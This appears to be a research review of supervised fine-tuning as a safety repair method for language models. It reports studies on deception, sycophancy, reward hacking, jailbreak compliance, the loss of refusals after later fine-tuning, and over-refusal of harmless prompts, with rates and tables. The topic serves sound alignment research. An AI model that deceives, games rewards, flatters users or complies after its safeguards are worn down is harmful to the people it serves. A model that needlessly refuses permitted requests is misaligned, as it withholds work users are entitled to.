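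### How SFT fared among the automated researchers' methods

The main scores in the study compare each method with the model before any repair, and do not include a standard SFT baseline. For each safety benchmark, the agents' score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b},$$

where $b$ is the original model's score and $s$ the tuned model's. On one hallucination test, the original model scored 0.577, so an improvement to 0.80 would count as 53%. Chen and colleagues report best results between 26% for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, averaged over several benchmarks. Some of that improvement might have come from any sensible SFT run, and the main results do not separate this part from what the more elaborate methods added.

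SFT was nonetheless the most common main training method, used in 56% of the proposals. Another 28% used preference optimisation, such as DPO. To protect general ability, 63% of the proposals included either replay or a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original.

On deception, where the agents closed 82% of the gap, the best method was SFT with LoRA. It trained Gemma-2-2B on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples built from the model's own answers. Some prompts contained a false statement that the model had to correct, and otherwise identical prompts contained a true one that it had to accept, so the model could not succeed by contradicting every statement. The best human proposal for deception also used plain SFT on the model's own answers. It cited a 2025 study by Irpan and colleagues, in which this kind of training left MMLU scores almost unchanged, while training on outdated answers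 from another source damaged capability.

For sycophancy, the winner instead used self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the full next-token probabilities of a "teacher" version of itself. The agents used activation steering to make the teacher less sycophantic. For the other eight faults, the study reports which methods the agents tended to propose but not what kind of training each winner used. For power seeking, 95% of the proposals were forms of preference optimisation, so the winner was probably not SFT.

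Chen and colleagues also reran the search on sycophancy with restrictions on the methods. This is the study's most direct test of SFT as a baseline.

| Methods allowed | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT, with public data only | 6.0% |
| SFT and self-distillation with a KL loss | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

SFT scored far below the other methods, partly because the agents' score is a geometric mean, which one weak result pulls down sharply. The two SFT-only runs closed 41.0% and 37.0% of the gap on a test of whether models flatter users when giving feedback, but only 1.5% and 1.1% on a test about personal disputes. Each restriction had just one run, on a model with 2 billion parameters, and the researchers did not check whether the restricted methods worked on new benchmarks.

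Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot express what self-distillation adds, whatever data it uses. This is too strong for the simplest form of self-distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. If the student's probabilities are $p$ and the teacher's are $p_T$, the gradient is $p - p_T$. SFT on answers sampled from the same teacher has the same gradient on average, but it uses only one sampled token at each position instead of the full set of probabilities. The student therefore learns more from each answer with self-distillation, which helps considerably when training lasts 30 minutes. A longer SFT run on samples from the same steered teacher might narrow the gap, but steering was not allowed in the SFT-only runs.

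## Harmful requests: refusals, over-refusal and other changes in behaviour

Using SFT to stop a model from answering harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too. This over-refusal can make the model less useful even when its scores in mathematics and general knowledge don't fall. Fine-tuning for some other purpose can do the opposite and make a model answer requests it used to refuse. Both effects depend heavily on the training examples, and some of the worst results for SFT come from training on short stock refusals.

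### How many safety examples are enough

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how the number of safety examples affects a model. They used LoRA to train pretrained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests to this data, with safe answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of which were refusals.

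Without safety examples in its training data, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples made the answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training data, made them much less harmful. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions obeyed harmful commands more often than models whose safety examples were phrased as commands.

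The model fine-tuned with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless test questions, such as where to shoot a photo. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this problem. Its scores on three question-answering tests were within 0.4 points of those of the model without safety examples, and a general test of answer quality showed no decline.

The SFT loss allows over-refusal. If alarming words appear in the training data mainly in requests that the model should refuse, refusing whenever such a word appears fits the examples about as well as judging what the user wants. Training on more examples of the same kind strengthens both behaviours.

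### Testing refusals with matched pairs

The 50 harmless questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full test has 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, it pairs a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) with one about how to kill a person.

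Pairs expose a model that reacts only to the words the two prompts share. Suppose that such a model refuses with probability $r$. It then answers the harmful prompt with probability $1-r$ and wrongly refuses the harmless one with probability $r$, so its two error rates always add up to 1:

$$(1-r) + r = 1.$$

Refusing more often, by itself, reduces compliance with harmful requests but increases refusals of harmless ones. To bring the sum of these two error rates below 1, the model has to respond to differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

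Röttger and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into full refusals, partial refusals and compliance. The table gives the percentages of full refusals, with partial refusals in brackets.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 (21.6) | 99.5 (0.5) |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 (15.6) | 97.5 (2.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 (0.8) | 23.5 (12.5) |
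| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6 (9.2) | 87.5 (9.0) |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 (2.0) | 97.5 (2.0) |

Mistral 7B did best on the harmless prompts, but only because it refused few prompts of any kind. These models date from 2023, so the figures are useful mainly for showing why a test needs both harmless and harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", or relying too heavily on certain words. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful contexts in the safety data, but they could not check because the developers had not published it.

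Measured over-refusal rates also depend on how researchers recognise refusals and write the harmless prompts, so two papers can report very different rates for equally cautious models. A simple text search counted one GPT-4 answer as a refusal because it began by expressing sympathy about a dead hamster. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refused harmless prompts that stated a protective purpose, such as explaining security measures, but refused about 18% to 20% of harmless prompts that shared sensitive keywords with their harmful counterparts.

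Developers can train on matched pairs as well as test on them. To fit both answers, a model has to distinguish the two prompts, so training pushes it to learn the difference. In some pairs from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts concern the same political event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion. Adding such pairs to the training data sharply reduced needless refusals on new political prompts, and the model still refused most of the harmful ones.

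The model's own answers can supply the harmless half of the training data, but not for the harmless prompts it refuses most consistently. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, samples four answers to each and trains on one that is not a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If its refusals had been spread evenly across prompts, nearly every prompt would have produced at least one usable answer, but 9% produced none, and the procedure drops these prompts.

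### A3: automating the choice of data and settings

Writing good pairs takes a lot of work, and so does finding the right balance between them. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automated both tasks as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Their Automated Alignment Agent, released in March 2026, starts from a single example of misbehaviour:

1. It proposes hypotheses about the kinds of prompt that cause the failure. Each new hypothesis changes at most two features of an earlier one.
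2. For each hypothesis, it writes 20 harmful prompts and makes 20 harmless counterparts by replacing the harmful parts.
3. It uses the model's error rates on both kinds of prompt to choose further hypotheses.
4. It sets aside about 10% of the hypotheses, preferably unusual ones, for a final test.
5. It trains the model with LoRA SFT, then adjusts the settings and the weight given to each kind of example, and trains again.

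The training data also includes ordinary prompts that the target model had answered before the repair (replay). The agent aims for a failure rate below 5% on the harmful prompts and a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests. Within those limits, it tries to minimise false positives, which are overly defensive answers to harmless prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested A3 on three faults in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: sycophancy, political bias and compliance with nested jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one prompt. For sycophancy, the user rejects a correct answer in the harmful prompts and corrects a wrong one in the harmless prompts. For political bias, the model has to present several views on contested topics without hedging on plain facts.

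On the sycophancy hypotheses set aside for the final test, the repaired model failed on 5.3% of harmful prompts and gave overly defensive answers to 1.1% of harmless ones. Putting 20 examples in the prompt instead of training on them led to failures on 35% of harmful prompts and overly defensive answers to 2.3% of harmless ones. The final test probably had only 100 to 120 prompts of each kind, so 1.1% is about one answer.

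The repairs also carried over to tests that A3 had not written. The figures are percentages, with margins of about 2.5 points.

| Test | Original model | After sycophancy repair | After political repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0 | 42.0 | – |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7 | – | 70.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| GPQA | 31.5 | 33.5 | 31.2 |

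General ability seems to have held up, though tests with these margins can't confirm that the loss was below 1%.

The main baseline was SFT on a random sample of A3's own generated prompts, with fixed settings that the researchers had tuned by hand. They tried five mixtures, in which replay always made up 15% of the data and harmful prompts made up between 10% and 90% of the rest. They report that A3 outperformed these mixtures. Since the prompt pool and training method were the same, the advantage must come from the weights and settings. But A3 had 30 rounds to find good ones, while the researchers tried five mixtures for the baseline.

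Two other baselines changed the data. In the one for nested jailbreaks, the researchers generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that produced the worst answers and rewrote those answers. After SFT on this set, the model still failed on 19.0% of the validation prompts, with 8.3% false positives. On the final test, the rates were 12.7% and 0.9%. Selecting prompts this way was not enough to reach the 5% target, perhaps because the prompts that cause the worst answers can all exploit the same few weaknesses.

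For sycophancy, the report on A3 tested training on the synthetic data of Wei and colleagues, using the replay mix and settings that had worked best for A3. This training raised the failure rate on the report's own tests and lowered performance on an outside sycophancy benchmark. The result supports the report's claim that A3's data is better, but the settings had been chosen for A3's data. Wei and colleagues' method also depends on removing claims that the model being trained cannot judge, and the report doesn't mention this step.

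These comparisons suggest that an SFT baseline often performs poorly because of its data and settings rather than a limit of SFT, since A3 itself trains with ordinary SFT. Settings also mattered in the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the settings chosen for Qwen, the fixed mixture reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. A3 avoided this damage by giving 85% of the training budget to replay, but it then improved only slightly on sycophancy, cutting failures by a little over 2% and false positives by 6%. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding safety data to a model's general post-training instead of applying it to a finished model.

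### The safety tax on reasoning models

Bianchi and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks, but safety SFT can do serious damage to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave this loss its name. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change in reasoning performance,

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0),$$

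where $J_r$ is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. A negative $\Delta_r$ means that the model has paid a tax.

Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, and compared two training sets of 1,000 harmful requests each. In DirectRefusal, each answer is a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the answers come from a DeepSeek model that reasons at length first. The table gives the percentage accuracy on three reasoning tests and the percentage of 1,000 test prompts that received harmful answers.

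| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal eliminated nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also eliminated fewer harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that this trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

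However, their SFT run was not a strong one. Every DirectRefusal example taught the model to think briefly and stop, and the run included no replay data to preserve its habit of working through ordinary problems. The learning rate of 0.00005 was also five times the typical value that Lambert gives, and training went through the data five times.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) replied in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* by training three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the same DirectRefusal data but with LoRA. This made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original scores, with slight drops in some cases. A LoRA rank of 1 was enough, and training only 16 middle layers often worked as well as training all of them. The result for middle layers fits the finding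 by Zong and colleagues that refusals depend most on a block of layers near the middle.

To explain the result, Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of the weight changes, which counts directions in proportion to their strength. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a change, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Full fine-tuning produced values of about 40 to 100 in most layers of the largest model. If refusing needs only one or a few directions, most of that change was unnecessary and may have disturbed the reasoning. However, LoRA did not avoid the trade-off when Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

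A second approach kept full fine-tuning but changed the data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite the reasoning and answers from three safety datasets in its own words before training it on them. They kept the original text whenever the rewrite was rambling or included comments on the rewriting instructions. The table gives average scores in percent for s1.1-7B, which scored 57.8% for reasoning and 38.3% for safety before this training.

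| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The rewrites recovered most of the lost reasoning ability with two of the datasets but little with STAR-1. With DirectRefusal, they also made the model somewhat easier to jailbreak, and its safety score on the jailbreak test fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. The recovery fits the evidence that training a model on another model's answers damages its general ability more than training it on its own. But rewriting a fixed line of reasoning also makes it more varied and probably longer, so familiarity may not be the only cause.

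Even the best repaired version remained 9 points below the original model. But Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so 1,000 stock refusals may be far more than a reasoning model needs. *SAVeR²* uses SFT only as a warm-up to teach the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning on prompts of moderate difficulty. The three safest of the 32 models compared in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) were all reasoning models, so finished models can combine reasoning with safety.

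### How later fine-tuning weakens refusals

Reasoning training raised s1.1-32B's share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before any safety training began. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* likewise warns that later training and distillation (training on another model's outputs) may systematically weaken safety.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can make chat models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Unlike emergent misalignment, this effect does not require bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through the Alpaca dataset and tested it on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the answers on a five-point harmfulness scale and gave 31.8% of them the worst rating. The original model was safer. A Llama 2 chat model also became less safe after ordinary fine-tuning. Alpaca's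 examples nearly always show the assistant doing what the user asks, so training on them may make a model more likely to start its answer by complying, whatever the request.

Adding safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data helped only partly. The rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more brought no clear gain. Qi and colleagues suggest that SFT on such examples cannot fully replace the reinforcement learning that had made the original model safe.

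The wording of the refusals may be another reason. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a stock refusal is easy to learn and to lose because it has little connection to the request or to the model's usual language. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening among its answers to ordinary requests appeared in only about 1% of them.

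The researchers compared the gradients at the model's output layer for different training answers to the same four harmful requests. A fixed refusal produced a gradient with a norm (overall size) of 58.6, close to the 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence. An answer written for the particular request produced only 7.3. A fixed explanation produced 26.2, so adding reasons to a template did not make it equivalent to an answer that fits the request. The measurements support the comparison between stock refusals and arbitrary text, but a large initial gradient doesn't prove that the model will soon forget what it learns.

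Their alternative, NEST, trains on varied refusals that explain what is wrong with each request and redirect the user. The researchers generate these refusals with an instruction-tuned model, after weakening its tendency to give stock refusals. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with different kinds of refusal, then on 10,000 more ordinary examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench after each stage. The last column divides the share of safe answers after the second stage by the share after the first.

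| Model | Training refusals | After safety SFT | After ordinary SFT | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock phrases | 49.3 | 74.8 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model's usual answers | 46.5 | 63.8 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NEST | 28.8 | 58.7 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock phrases | 23.9 | 86.5 | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model's usual answers | 18.3 | 73.2 | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 10.5 | 70.1 | 33% |
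| Llama-3-8B | Stock phrases | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chat model's usual answers | 37.7 | 68.7 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | NEST | 35.1 | 60.6 | 61% |

After the ordinary training, the NEST version of every model gave the fewest harmful answers. It also kept more of its initial safety than the version trained on stock phrases. Compared with the version trained on the chat model's usual answers, it clearly kept more only in Llama; in Qwen, it gave fewer harmful answers at the end because it started out safer. All nine versions still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests, so explanatory refusals slow the loss of safety but don't prevent it.

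The advantage also appeared after training on school mathematics. Llama's refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock phrases and from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST. The experiments don't separate the effects of the refusals' length, variety and relevance to the request. The explanatory refusals for Llama averaged 117 words, compared with 36 for the version generated without first weakening the stock refusals.

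Explanatory refusals did not reduce over-refusal. On XSTest, the Llama model refused 9.6% of harmless prompts and 75.5% of harmful ones after NEST, compared with 9.2% and 76.0% after training on stock phrases. This is consistent with the work on matched pairs, since explaining why a request is harmful gives the model no practice with harmless requests that resemble it.

Recovery examples, which Qi, Panda and colleagues had used against fixed harmful openings, gave mixed results here. Combined with stock phrases, they reduced harmful answers after safety SFT in Mistral but raised them from 49.3% to 64.8% in Qwen and from 41.9% to 77.4% in Llama. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues think that showing these models unsafe text before the refusal can encourage unsafe answers. A remedy that works on a chat model with existing safety training may therefore fail on a base model that is learning to refuse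 for the first time.

Models made safe by methods other than SFT can also lose their refusals when they are fine-tuned again. After Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used DPO to make an instruction-tuned Mistral model safe, it gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the requests. After SFT on ordinary instructions, the rate was 75.4%, or 71.3% if NEST had chosen the preferred answers for DPO. A developer who fine-tunes a safe model for a new task therefore needs to test its refusals again, whichever method produced them.
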